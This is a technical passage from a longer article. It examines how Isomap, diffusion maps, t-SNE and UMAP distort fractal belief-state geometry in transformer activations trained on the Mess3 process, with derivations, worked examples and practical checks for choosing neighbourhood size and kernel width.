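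A matrix of inner products cannot have negative eigenvalues, so if $B$ has any, no arrangement of points in any number of dimensions has exactly these distances.

### On a flat, convex region, Isomap becomes PCA

Suppose the path lengths equal the straight distances, and let $Y$ be the matrix whose rows are the centred activations. Then $B = YY^\top$, while PCA uses the eigenvectors of $Y^\top Y$. If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of $Y^\top Y$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $Yu$ is an eigenvector of $YY^\top$ with the same eigenvalue and length $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Isomap therefore gives the same coordinates as PCA, up to reflection, or rotation where eigenvalues are equal. It also shares PCA's main weakness, which is that a strong irrelevant direction displaces a belief direction. The remedy is again to keep a third coordinate.

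Path lengths do approach straight distances if the region is flat, convex and densely sampled. A path made of straight links can never be shorter than the straight line between its ends. For the other direction, let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any place in the region to the nearest data point. Arias-Castro and Le Gouic (2017), in *Unconstrained and Curvature-Constrained Shortest-Path Distances and their Approximation*, give the bound as

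$$d_G \le \left(1 + \frac{4\delta}{r}\right) d \qquad \text{if } \delta \le r/4 ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest route inside the region. In a convex region that route is the straight line.

The bound is very loose. On a regular triangular grid, a radius of $4\delta$ gives each point 18 neighbours. The bound then guarantees only that paths are at most twice the true length, although on this grid they are never more than 3.5 per cent too long. *Minimax Estimation of Distances on a Surface and Minimax Manifold Learning* (2020) reports a sharper bound for surfaces that unroll into a convex region, with $(\delta/r)^2$ in place of $\delta/r$.

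On a curved surface, links can also be too long, because they cut across bends and between folds. Bernstein and colleagues proved the general result in 2000. In the version that Trosset and Büyükbaş (2020) give in *Rehabilitating Isomap*, every path length is within a fraction $\lambda$ of the true distance along the surface if

$$r < s_0, \qquad r < \frac{2}{\pi}\, r_0 \sqrt{24\lambda}, \qquad \delta < \frac{\lambda r}{4}.$$

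Here $r_0$ is the radius of the tightest bend in any shortest route on the surface, and $s_0$ is the branch separation, roughly the distance between adjacent folds. The first two conditions keep links short enough to follow the surface, and the third requires enough data. If every point has the same number of neighbours, Tenenbaum and colleagues require that number to grow in proportion to the density of the data. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover keeping $k = 15$ while adding ever more contexts. They also warn that very uneven density can make the required sample size impractically large, and belief states from Mess3 are extremely unevenly distributed.

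To return the original coordinates, Isomap needs accurate path lengths and a surface that can be laid flat without stretching and is convex once flat. A rolled-up rectangle, the "Swiss roll", is such a surface, and Isomap works well on it. *Diffusion Maps is not Dimensionality Reduction* (Candanedo and Patiño, 2026) reports that Isomap recovered the sheet with fewer coordinates than diffusion maps or UMAP.

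A patch of a sphere fails the first condition because no map can flatten it without distortion. The same problem arises with activations taken after the final LayerNorm, which bends the belief triangle into a patch of an ellipsoid unless the triangle's plane passes through the origin. Isomap could not flatten that patch exactly even if the triangle had no holes.

### Detours round the holes

The second condition fails for almost every belief fractal. *Hessian eigenmaps* (Donoho and Grimes, 2003) shows the effect of such a failure on 600 points from a Swiss roll with a rectangular strip missing from the middle. Isomap made the missing region much too large and warped the rest of the sheet around it.

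Trosset and Büyükbaş object to calling this a failure. They point out that path lengths can converge without convexity, so Isomap gives a reasonable picture of distances along the surface, which really are longer around a hole. In their simplest example, they placed 200 equally spaced points on a closed curve of length 2. The distances along the curve are the same whether it is a circle or a thin rectangle, so Isomap draws the same circle for both. The matrix $B$ has 100 positive eigenvalues and 99 negative ones. Their defence is sound if the goal is to recover distances along the surface. For belief states, however, the goal is an affine copy of the simplex, which Isomap doesn't provide because it can turn a rectangle into a circle.

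For Mess3, we can calculate the size of the effect from the matrices if we assume that the network stores beliefs on a flat surface. The numbers in the rest of this subsection are calculated this way, not measured on a trained network.

For an equilateral triangular hole with sides of length $s$, the straight-line distance from the middle of one side to the opposite corner is $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}s = 0.866s$. The shortest path around the hole follows half a side and then a whole one, which is $1.5s$, or 1.73 times as long. Between the middles of two sides, the straight-line distance is $0.5s$ and the path around is $s$, twice as long.

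In the worked example ($x = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.6$), the central hole has sides 2/7 as long as the simplex's. The detours are slightly smaller than the ideal ones because the pieces around the hole have holes of their own, so no belief lies exactly in the middle of a side of the central hole. The nearest equivalent is (0.471, 0.265, 0.265), which the observer reaches after a long run of 1s, then a 2 and a 0. The straight-line distance from there to the opposite corner of the hole, (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), is 0.40, and the shortest route through the fractal is about 0.63, or 1.6 times as long.

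Six points illustrate how this changes the picture: the three outer corners of the data and the three corners of the hole. The table gives the distances between them as fractions of the outer triangle's side.

| Pair | Straight distance | Shortest route through the fractal |
|---|---|---|
| Two outer corners | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Two corners of the hole | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Outer corner and an adjacent corner of the hole | 0.50 | 0.51 |
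| Outer corner and the opposite corner of the hole | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Only the last distance changes much, because only that route goes round the hole. Classical scaling fits this distance by pushing the hole's corners outwards. Their distance from the centre is 0.39 times that of the outer corners in the true figure and 0.51 times in the embedding of these six points, so the hole's share of the outer triangle's area rises from 15 to 26 per cent. Adding the nine points where the pieces' own parts touch raises these values to about 0.53 and 28 per cent.

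The same push bends the outline. When an edge is straight, its midpoint is half as far from the centre as the corners are. That ratio is 0.39 in the true figure, whose edges dent slightly inward, and 0.53 in the embedded figure, whose edges bulge slightly outward. The affine score on these 15 points is still about 0.98. The hole is a much more sensitive check, and comparing its share of the area in the PCA and Isomap pictures doesn't require knowing the true beliefs.

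In the worked example, Isomap can also overestimate distances between the three main pieces. Each pair of pieces meets at a single point, so every direct route between them passes through that point. The contexts near it are long runs of one token followed by a single different token, and a sample may contain few of them. If the graph misses the link between two pieces, routes between them go through the third piece, and the distance between the two pieces' outer corners rises from 1.01 to about 1.43.

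At the founding experiment's settings ($x = 0.05$, $\alpha = 0.85$), Isomap should distort distances less. The pieces overlap there, so the routes between them don't all pass through a single point, and the central hole is smaller. The hole lengthens the route from an outer corner to the hole's opposite corner by about 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the central hole alone in the worked example.

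### Choosing the neighbourhood size

If the neighbourhood is too small, the graph splits into separate parts. Tenenbaum and colleagues suggest deleting the few points cut off from the main part. On a fractal with gaps, this could delete whole pieces. At $x = 0.11$ and $\alpha = 0.79$, for example, the smallest gap between the three main pieces is about 0.14, and the simplex's sides are 1.41 long. Any smaller radius splits the graph into at least three parts, and deleting all but the largest would remove two corners of the triangle. A graph based on nearest neighbours splits even more easily, because a point at the edge of a gap links across it only after linking to all the closer points on its own side.

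A larger neighbourhood lets links cross the holes. In the worked example, the shortest link from a belief along one side of the central hole to the opposite corner is about 0.40 long on the same scale, so links can span the hole this way once the radius exceeds that length. The detours then shrink, and the embedding improves. When every point links to every other, all paths are straight lines and Isomap is exactly PCA. This is the best neighbourhood for a flat fractal, so Isomap has no advantage over PCA there. On a curved surface, the same long links would cut across the bends, which removes the reason for using Isomap.

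Four checks show which of these situations a given setting has produced. The entries assume a flat belief surface and little noise.

| Check | Graph in pieces | Links follow the fractal | Links cross the holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected parts of the graph | Two or more | One | One |
| Path length divided by straight distance | Infinite for some pairs | About 1.6 across the central hole of the worked example | Close to 1 |
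| Most negative eigenvalue of $B$, relative to the largest positive one | Not defined for the whole figure | About a tenth in the six-point calculation | Close to 0 |
| Effect of increasing $k$ or $r$ | Pieces join and the picture jumps | Holes shrink and the outline straightens | The picture settles on PCA's |

The ratio in the second row also rises on a curved surface, so it doesn't identify the cause on its own. Repeating the calculation over a wide range of $k$ is more informative than using a single value. If the Isomap picture steadily approaches PCA's and its holes shrink as $k$ grows, the differences at smaller $k$ probably came from detours.

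### Noise and short-circuits

Balasubramanian and Schwartz raised the best-known objection to Isomap in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability* (2002). A single link between two folds of a surface, called a short-circuit, changes the shortest paths between many pairs of points and can ruin the whole embedding. They added a little noise to a Swiss roll of 1,000 points and kept the neighborhood radius of 5 that had worked without noise. The resulting embedding was badly folded.

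In a reply published with the comment, Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford showed that a slightly smaller radius solved the problem. They chose the radius by checking the share of points outside the largest connected part of the graph and the residual variance, which is one minus the squared correlation between path lengths and distances in the embedding. For the noisy roll, the residual variance was at most 0.01 for radii between 3.5 and 4.6, and 0.25 at a radius of 5. The method tolerated noise of up to about 12 per cent of the distance between folds with 1,000 points, and up to 20 per cent with 2,000 points. The objection therefore applies mainly to a radius fixed in advance, and much less to one chosen by checking a range. Both quantities require only the activations, so they can be computed for belief networks too.

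A flat triangle has no folds for the graph to connect by mistake. A link across a hole is a short-circuit, but its length is the correct straight-line distance. The residual variance also falls as links cross the holes, because straight-line distances in a plane fit a plane perfectly. The rule from the reply therefore favours large neighbourhoods on a flat fractal. That is the right choice here, although it makes Isomap approach PCA.

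Noise outside the triangle's plane does more damage. In the noisy control cloud described earlier, two contexts with the same belief are typically 0.16 apart, so a radius below that leaves most points with few or no neighbours. At a radius of 0.2, a typical link covers at most 0.12 in the triangle's plane, which makes long paths about 1.7 times too long. At a radius of 0.5, they are about 1.06 times too long. Stretching every long path by the same factor changes only the picture's scale, but links long enough to overcome the noise also cross the smaller holes, and the short distances that contain the fractal's detail are mostly noise. Reducing the activations to ten principal components first would cut the typical noise distance from 0.16 to about 0.06, provided the belief directions are among the ten.

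### Landmark Isomap

Standard Isomap is manageable for a few thousand well-spread contexts. For all 88,572 prefixes of a ten-token Mess3 network, the landmark version in de Silva and Tenenbaum's *Global Versus Local Methods in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* is more practical. It computes path lengths only from a few landmarks, arranges the landmarks by classical scaling, and then places each remaining point using a linear function of its squared path lengths to the landmarks. A plane needs at least three landmarks that are not in a line.

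On a Swiss roll of 2,000 points, de Silva and Tenenbaum found that even four random landmarks gave nearly the same result as the full method. Three landmarks chosen to lie almost in a line produced an affine distortion, which would be harmless for belief states.

The choice of landmarks matters more for a fractal. Suppose the three landmarks are the outer corners of the worked example, which farthest-point sampling tends to pick early. The paths between them are almost straight, so the landmarks form a nearly perfect triangle. But the paths to the hole's corners detour around the hole, so the formula places those corners at 0.57 of the outer corners' distance from the centre instead of 0.39. The hole then takes up about a third of the triangle, compared with 28 per cent in the 15-point calculation, because no landmark near the hole balances the error. Landmarks for a belief fractal should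 therefore include points around the hole as well as at the corners, and a second run with different landmarks shows how much the picture depends on the choice.

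## Diffusion maps: coordinates from a random walk on the data

Isomap measures the distance between two points along a single route, so one bad link can change that distance. Diffusion maps use a random walk that jumps between nearby activations, and two points count as close if walks from both tend to end in the same places. This takes all routes into account, so each link matters less. But even a flat, evenly filled triangle comes out with curved sides in the resulting coordinates. The evidence in this section consists of derivations and of measurements on artificial shapes, not on transformer activations.

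### The walk and its slow modes

Coifman and Lafon (2006), in *Diffusion maps*, set out the algorithm. For activations $a_1,\dots,a_n$, it has four steps:

1. Give every pair a weight that falls with distance, $k_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2/\varepsilon)$. The kernel width $\sqrt\varepsilon$ sets how far a typical jump can go.
2. Estimate how crowded each point's surroundings are by $q_i = \sum_j k_{ij}$, and correct the weights to $\tilde k_{ij} = k_{ij}/(q_i q_j)^{\gamma}$. The density exponent $\gamma$ is usually between 0 and 1. (Coifman and Lafon call it $\alpha$, which here already stands for a parameter of Mess3.)
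3. Divide each row by its sum, $P_{ij} = \tilde k_{ij}/\sum_m \tilde k_{im}$. The result is the probability of jumping from point $i$ to point $j$.
4. Find the eigenvectors $P\psi_l = \lambda_l\psi_l$, ordered so that $1=\lambda_0>\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$. Drop $\psi_0$, which is constant, and use $\lambda_l^t\,\psi_l(i)$ as the $l$-th coordinate of point $i$.

The number $t$ is the diffusion time, the number of jumps. The diffusion distance compares where two walks might be after $t$ jumps:

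$$D_t(i,j)^2 = \sum_u \frac{\bigl(P^t_{iu}-P^t_{ju}\bigr)^2}{s_u} = \sum_{l\ge1}\lambda_l^{2t}\bigl(\psi_l(i)-\psi_l(j)\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $s_u$ is the share of time that the walk spends at point $u$ in the long run. The second equality, which holds for suitably scaled eigenvectors, means that straight-line distances in the full set of coordinates equal diffusion distances. A plot of the first two coordinates keeps only two terms of this sum.

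We can think of $\psi$ as giving each point a temperature. Multiplying by $P$ replaces each temperature with the average temperature after one jump of the random walk, which evens out differences. An eigenvector is a pattern that keeps its shape while its values are multiplied by $\lambda$ at every step. The first coordinates are the patterns that fade most slowly. On a long strip, the slowest-fading pattern is warm at one end and cold at the other.

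With many points, a narrow kernel and $\gamma=1$, these patterns approach those of heat spreading over the surface. No heat crosses the boundary, so each pattern must level off there (the Neumann condition). A linear coordinate has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot be one of these patterns.

On an interval of length $L$, the slowest mode is $\cos(\pi x/L)$ and the next is $\cos(2\pi x/L) = 2\cos^2(\pi x/L)-1$. The second coordinate is a function of the first, so it adds no new direction, and plotting one against the other turns a line segment into part of a parabola. Akwei, Atkins and colleagues (2024) found this curve in simulations with 5,000 random points in *Convergence, optimization and stability of singular eigenmaps*.

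### A filled triangle becomes a deltoid

For an evenly filled equilateral triangle of side $L$, we can write down the first two coordinates exactly. The lowest non-zero eigenvalue of the heat problem is $16\pi^2/(9L^2)$, and it is double, meaning that two independent modes share it. If $b_1,b_2,b_3$ are the barycentric coordinates of a point, the two modes are the real and imaginary parts of

$$Z = e^{i\theta_1}+e^{i\theta_2}+e^{i\theta_3},$$

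$$\theta_1=\tfrac{2\pi}{3}(b_1-b_2),\qquad \theta_2=-\tfrac{2\pi}{3}(2b_1+b_2),\qquad \theta_3=\tfrac{2\pi}{3}(b_1+2b_2).$$

The three angles vary linearly over the triangle and always sum to zero. Each has a squared slope of $16\pi^2/(9L^2)$, so all three waves have the required eigenvalue. The boundary condition also holds. On the side where $b_3=0$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ differ by $2\pi$, so their waves are equal. A small step inwards changes these two angles by opposite amounts and leaves $\theta_1$ unchanged, so the changes in the two waves cancel. The other two sides work the same way.

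*Minimizing Neumann fundamental tones of triangles* (Laugesen and Siudeja, 2009) gives the same double eigenvalue for a triangle of side 1, with two real modes $u_1$ and $u_2$. Expanding $u_2 - iu_1$ gives exactly the sum above.

The image of the triangle is a deltoid, a curve with three cusps and inward-bending sides. The corners land at distance 3 from the centre and the midpoints of the sides at distance 1, whereas an affine map would put the midpoints at 1.5. On the line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side, the formula reduces to $Z = 1-2\cos(\pi b_3)$:

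| Belief in the third state (the other two are equal) | Position under an affine map | Position in the diffusion map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.55 | 2.90 |
| 2/3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1/3 (the centre) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.5 | −1 |

*Orthogonal polynomials associated with the deltoid curve* (Zribi, 2014) proves that this map is one-to-one, so it neither folds nor tears the triangle. The corners also keep their order. But near a corner, the map makes small distances proportional to their squares, so fine detail there is very hard to see. The affine score is 0.96 despite this shrinkage and the visibly curved outline.

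As with equal eigenvalues in PCA, any rotation of the two modes is an equally good pair, so different samples give rotated copies of the same picture. The rotation doesn't matter for a single plot, but averaging coordinates over several runs without aligning them first would blur the figure.

A network may store the triangle stretched, and diffusion maps can distort it further. Stretching splits the double eigenvalue, and the slowest mode then varies along the long direction. If the stretch is large enough, the second coordinate is a harmonic of the first, as on the interval, and the triangle collapses to a curve. If we approximate the triangle as a slice of a disc, which is reasonable for thin triangles, this happens when the apex angle falls below about 32 degrees, which corresponds to stretching an equilateral triangle to roughly twice its height. For Mess3, selecting the belief plane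 with PCA and whitening the two components before running diffusion maps avoids the problem.

### What changes on a fractal

The deltoid requires a filled triangle. Mess3 nearly fills one at $\alpha=0.01$ and $x=0.01$, but at most settings it has holes at many scales, so the theorems about smooth surfaces don't apply.

Mathematicians have worked out what replaces them for one famous fractal, the Sierpiński gasket, which consists of three half-size copies of itself that touch at single points. *Szegö limit theorems on the Sierpiński gasket* (Okoudjou, Rogers and Strichartz, 2008) summarises the theory, which is mainly due to Jun Kigami. It approximates the gasket by finer and finer graphs and takes the limit of the random walks on them. Halving the size of a smooth region makes heat spread across it four times as fast. On the gasket the factor is five, because a random walker has to find its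 way around the holes, which slow it more over longer distances.

The gasket's slowest mode also has multiplicity two, and Akwei and colleagues report that the first two coordinates give a recognisable gasket. They do not prove this for random samples or for the usual distance-based kernel, though their simulations support it.

The picture is recognisable but distorted. We can calculate it point by point, because the modes on one graph determine those on the next finer graph. The outer sides are perfectly straight, unlike those of the deltoid, and the corners of the central hole are exactly where an affine map would put them, but the sides of the hole bulge towards the outer corners. If the outer corners are at distance 1 from the centre, the middle of each side of the hole moves from 0.25 to 0.65. The hole's share of the outer triangle's area grows from 25 per cent to about 76 per cent,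 based on twelve points along its edge. Over the 15 points where pieces touch or end at the first two levels, the affine score is about 0.93.

Higher coordinates are even less useful. Many eigenvalues of the gasket are repeated, some very many times, and most modes are localised, meaning that they are zero outside a small part of the figure. As a coordinate, a localised mode therefore gives most of the figure the same value. Okoudjou and colleagues count the modes for a version of the problem in which the three outer corners are held at zero. Three of the lowest twelve are each non-zero only on two quarter-size triangles that meet at a corner of the central hole. These three are also modes of the ordinary walk, because they vanish near the outer corners.

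In the worked example ($x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$), the pieces of Mess3's belief set join in the same pattern as the gasket's, but the belief update shrinks them unevenly and to less than half size. The level-by-level calculation therefore doesn't apply, and *The Decimation Method for Laplacians on Fractals* (2013) notes that it fails even for some exactly self-similar fractals. Although the numbers above don't carry over to Mess3, the distortion has the same cause. Few routes connect pieces that meet only at narrow points, so the walk crosses between them slowly and the holes should look too large.

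The effect can be drastic when the data has real gaps. At $\alpha=0.79$ and $x=0.11$, the smallest gap between the main pieces is about 0.14. With a kernel width of 0.05, a jump across it has a weight of $\exp(-0.14^2/0.05^2)$, or about 0.0004. The walk almost never leaves its piece, so the two slowest modes are nearly constant on each piece. The first two coordinates therefore collapse each of the three pieces almost to a point, hiding the detail inside it.

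### The coordinates are there, but spread over many modes

The Swiss-roll experiment by Candanedo and Patiño separates whether an embedding contains the right coordinates from whether it makes them visible, which a plot alone can't do. They sampled points evenly from a 60-by-10 sheet, rolled it up, and embedded it with Isomap, UMAP and diffusion maps in 1 to 1,024 dimensions. For each embedding, they fitted the best affine map to the points' true positions on the sheet and measured the error.

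Isomap had a low error with very few dimensions but hardly improved with more. UMAP was in between. Diffusion maps did poorly with few dimensions, then improved steadily and ended with the lowest error of the three.

The theory of the strip explains the slow start. The modes of a rectangle with sides $L_1$ and $L_2$ are products of cosines with eigenvalues

$$\pi^2\left(\frac{p^2}{L_1^2}+\frac{r^2}{L_2^2}\right),\qquad p,r=0,1,2,\dots$$

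For a sheet six times as long as it is wide, the first five non-constant modes vary only along its length. The first mode across the width has the same eigenvalue as the sixth harmonic along the length. In Candanedo and Patiño's plots, pairing the first mode with the sixth also produces a sheet-like picture.

A plot can have a high affine score here without recovering both dimensions. By the same formula, the first mode alone accounts for 98.6 per cent of the variance in position along the length. Since the length contributes most of the total variance, a plot of the first two modes would have an affine score of about 0.96 even though it shows a curve and loses the width entirely.

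The good result at high dimensions depends on knowing the true coordinates, because the affine map was a regression that found the combination of modes that best reproduced them. Candanedo and Patiño call it an oracle for this reason. Applied to belief states, it would be a linear probe on diffusion coordinates, and fitting it would require knowing the beliefs. With hundreds of coordinates, such a regression can also overfit the sample. Candanedo and Patiño report no test on held-out points, so their lowest errors may be somewhat optimistic.

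For the filled triangle, extra modes help only a little. *Neumann eigenvalue sums on triangles are (mostly) minimal for equilaterals* (2011) lists the next two distinct eigenvalues as three times the lowest, with one mode, and four times the lowest, with two. Adding these three modes to the regression raises the affine score from 0.96 to about 0.975.

### Kernel width

If a kernel is too narrow, the walk can get stuck at a single point because too few others are within reach. *Ordered Diffusion Kernels* (2026) checks for this using the largest probability of staying put, and treats a value above, say, 0.9 as a sign that the width is too small. The check can miss the problem when the sample contains duplicates. If there are 130 copies of the same context, the walk can move freely among them without reaching other contexts.

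The other lower limit on the kernel width is the size of the noise. Coifman and Lafon show that the approximation holds only above it. In the noisy control cloud described earlier, two contexts with the same belief are typically 0.16 apart, so the weights of a narrower kernel mostly reflect noise.

A common automatic rule can choose such a width. It adds up all the weights, $S(\varepsilon)=\sum_{ij}k_{ij}$, plots $\log S$ against $\log\varepsilon$ and picks the width where the slope is greatest. *Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data* (2022) explains that this slope should be about half the dimension of the data, so about 1 for a filled triangle. On a fractal, it should be about half the correlation dimension. But noise in 64 directions makes the data look high-dimensional at small scales. For 5,000 points spread evenly over the triangle with the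 noise of the control cloud, the slope would peak at roughly 3.4, at a width of about 0.09. A peak far above 1 is therefore a warning that noise may have determined the chosen width. As with Isomap, running PCA first removes most of the noise.

At the other extreme, a very wide kernel turns the method into PCA. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than every squared distance, then

$$k_{ij}\approx 1-\frac{\lVert a_i\rVert^2+\lVert a_j\rVert^2-2\,a_i\cdot a_j}{\varepsilon}.$$

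Suppose the activations have mean zero and covariance $S$. Only the last term involves both points, so applying $P$ to a linear coordinate $u^\top a$ gives $(2/\varepsilon)\,u^\top S a$ plus a constant. The leading modes are therefore the principal components, each with an eigenvalue of $2/\varepsilon$ times its variance. The density correction does not change this, because it affects only the terms that involve one point.

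On a flat belief surface, widening the kernel should therefore straighten the sides and shrink the holes until the picture matches PCA's. As with Isomap, the best setting for a flat surface makes the method redundant. Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning*, often set the kernel width to the median distance between points. In a filled triangle, the average distance is more than a third of the side, which is enough to bridge the central hole in both the worked example and the founding experiment. With this rule, a good picture may come more from the method's similarity to PCA than from the random walk.

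*Sharp error estimates for target measure diffusion maps* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which random error grows as the kernel narrows and systematic error grows as it widens. One compromise is to vary the width with the density of the data, but the method in *Variable Bandwidth Diffusion Kernels* (2014) requires the dimension of the surface, and it is unclear which dimension to use for a fractal.

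### Density, diffusion time and choice of modes

The density exponent $\gamma$ controls how strongly the walk drifts toward dense regions. In the smooth limit, this drift is twice as strong at $\gamma=0$ as at $\gamma=\tfrac12$, and it disappears at $\gamma=1$. Coifman and Lafon showed the effect on closed curves with unevenly spaced points. With $\gamma=1$ the embedding was a perfect circle, while $\gamma=0$ produced corners where the points were dense.

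This matters for Mess3 because, at the founding experiment's settings, about half of the contexts sampled from the process fall in three tiny clusters. With $\gamma=0$, the walk would tend to stay in these clusters, and the embedding would shrink towards three points. $\gamma=1$ is the better default, though it can even out the density only at scales larger than the kernel width. Thinning the contexts beforehand so that they are evenly spread is more direct.

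The diffusion time hardly matters for a plot. Changing it multiplies each coordinate by a constant, which is an affine map, so the affine score of a given set of coordinates stays the same. A longer diffusion time mainly shrinks the later coordinates relative to the first ones. This changes diffusion distances and can change which coordinates are dropped by a rule that removes small ones.

The choice of modes matters much more. Dsilva and colleagues propose a test for harmonics that doesn't need the true coordinates. They predict each new mode's value at every point from the earlier modes, using a linear regression fitted to the other points, weighting the nearest most heavily. A small error means the mode repeats a known direction, and a large error suggests a new one. On a strip more than twice as long as it is wide, the second mode is a harmonic, so the test should reject it. In their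 example, the test has to skip the second and third modes to reach the fourth, which varies across the width.

The test should work on a belief fractal shaped like a stretched triangle, where the problem is the same as on the strip. Localised modes are harder to handle because they change abruptly over short distances. A local regression may predict them badly, so the test may count them as new directions. A third or fourth accepted mode is therefore weak evidence of a third belief dimension unless it varies smoothly over the whole fractal.

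## t-SNE and UMAP: neighbourhoods kept, distances and density lost

t-SNE and UMAP choose a separate kernel width for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, whereas diffusion maps use one width for the whole data set. This makes t-SNE and UMAP good at showing which activations are close together, but they draw dense and sparse regions at similar sizes. They therefore cannot be relied on for an affine copy of the belief simplex. That conclusion follows from the two methods' objectives. The measurements in this section come from artificial shapes, single-cell biology and language models, not from transformers trained on HMMs.

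### How t-SNE places points

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method. It first converts distances between activations $a_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\bigl(-\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\bigr)}{\sum_{m\ne i}\exp\bigl(-\lVert a_i-a_m\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\bigr)} .$$

We can read $p_{j|i}$ as the chance that point $i$ would pick $j$ as its neighbour. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets how far point $i$ looks. The user doesn't choose it directly but sets one number for all points, the perplexity $\mathcal P$, and the algorithm searches for the $\sigma_i$ that satisfies

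$$-\sum_{j} p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} = \log_2 \mathcal P .$$

If a point divided its probability equally among 30 others, its perplexity would be 30, so perplexity works as a soft neighbour count. t-SNE then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points $n$, so that $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$ sums to one over all ordered pairs.

For the positions $y_i$ on the plane, t-SNE uses a Student-t curve, which falls off more slowly than a Gaussian:

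$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}} .$$

It moves the points to minimise the KL divergence $\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. The gradient shows what happens at each step:

$$\frac{\partial \mathrm{KL}}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2} .$$

Pairs with $p_{ij}>q_{ij}$ move together and the others move apart.

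t-SNE loses absolute scale when it solves for $\sigma_i$. If every distance from point $i$ were ten times smaller, $\sigma_i$ would also be ten times smaller and the probabilities would stay the same. On the plane, all points share one scale, the 1 in $1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2$. A tight group and a loose group with the same internal pattern therefore come out at about the same size.

t-SNE also ignores any constant added to all the squared distances, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build their main results on this property. It has one benefit for activations. In the noisy control cloud described earlier, the noise adds about 0.026 to every squared distance, with random variation of about 0.0045. t-SNE cancels the first number and has to cope only with the second, which would hide differences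 between beliefs less than about 0.07 apart. The cost is that the plot cannot show how much noise surrounds the belief plane.

### How UMAP places points

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the computation is a graph followed by a layout. Each point gets links to its $k$ nearest neighbours. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from point $i$ to the nearest of them, leaving out exact copies. The link from $i$ to $j$ has the weight

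$$w_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\ \lVert a_i-a_j\rVert-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),
\qquad \text{with } \sigma_i \text{ chosen so that } \sum_{j} w_{j|i} = \log_2 k .$$

A small example shows how much this discards. Take $k=4$, so that the weights must add up to 2, and consider three points with neighbours at these distances:

| Distances to the four neighbours | Weights |
|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
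| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |
| 0.101, 0.102, 0.103, 0.104 | 1, 0.54, 0.30, 0.16 |

Solving for $\sigma_i$ removes the difference between the first two rows, and subtracting $\rho_i$ removes the difference between the first and third. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, however far away it is.

The two directions of a link usually have different weights. UMAP combines them by what it calls a fuzzy union,

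$$w_{ij} = w_{j|i}+w_{i|j}-w_{j|i}\,w_{i|j},$$

which is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. Weights of 0.54 and 0.16 combine to 0.61, so a link that matters to only one of its ends still survives.

On the plane, the similarity is $v_{ij} = 1/(1+s\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2c})$. The constants $s$ and $c$ follow from a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points may pack. With $s=c=1$ this is the Student-t curve again. UMAP minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights,

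$$\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\log\frac{w_{ij}}{v_{ij}}+(1-w_{ij})\log\frac{1-w_{ij}}{1-v_{ij}}\right].$$

The first term attracts and the second repels. Writing $d$ for the distance between two points on the plane, their derivatives give

$$\text{attraction: } -\frac{2sc\,d^{2(c-1)}}{1+s\,d^{2c}}\,(y_i-y_j),\qquad
\text{repulsion: } \frac{2c}{d^2(1+s\,d^{2c})}\,(y_i-y_j).$$

UMAP visits links in proportion to their weight. At each visit, it pulls the two linked points together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points, which it treats as unlinked. It samples these points because calculating the repulsion between all pairs would be slow.

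Repeated contexts can leave t-SNE and UMAP unable to find a suitable bandwidth. If three of a point's 15 neighbours are exact copies of it, UMAP gives those three and the nearest distinct neighbour a weight of 1 each, which exceeds the required total of 3.9. t-SNE has no solution when a point has more exact copies than the perplexity.

### What happens to the corners of Mess3

In the worked example ($x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$), beliefs are packed much more densely near the corners, where one token repeats, than where the tokens keep changing. The table compares contexts that end in a run of 0s with contexts that end in the three tokens in rotation, such as 0, 1, 2, 0. Each ten-token context is counted once, and beliefs are assumed to be exact. The width is the side of an equilateral triangle with the same area as the patch that contains the contexts. The whole simplex has sides of 1.41.

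| Length of shared ending | Contexts in the patch | Width, ending in a run | Width, ending in rotation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 729 | 0.016 | 0.062 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 27 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 20 |

The last row shows the patches relevant to a perplexity of about 30. One is 20 times as wide as the other, but each holds 27 contexts, so t-SNE would draw them at about the same size. In a trained network both widths are below the resolution limit of about 0.02, so near the corners t-SNE mostly enlarges the network's error. A perplexity of several hundred avoids that, but t-SNE still has to reconcile patches that differ almost fourfold in width.

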